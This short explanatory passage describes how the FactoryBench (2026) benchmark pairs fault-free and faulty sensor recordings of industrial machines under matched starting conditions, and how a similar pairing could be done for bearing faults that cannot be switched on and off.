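Physical recordings never match perfectly. *FactoryBench* (2026) describes a way to limit the mismatch for industrial machines whose faults can be triggered at a chosen moment. Researchers record one run without the fault and several with it, under the same starting conditions, and keep the faulty run whose sensor readings before the fault are closest to those of the normal run. They can't switch a pit in a bearing on and off, but they could make several recordings with and without the weight and pair those with the closest speed, load and temperature.
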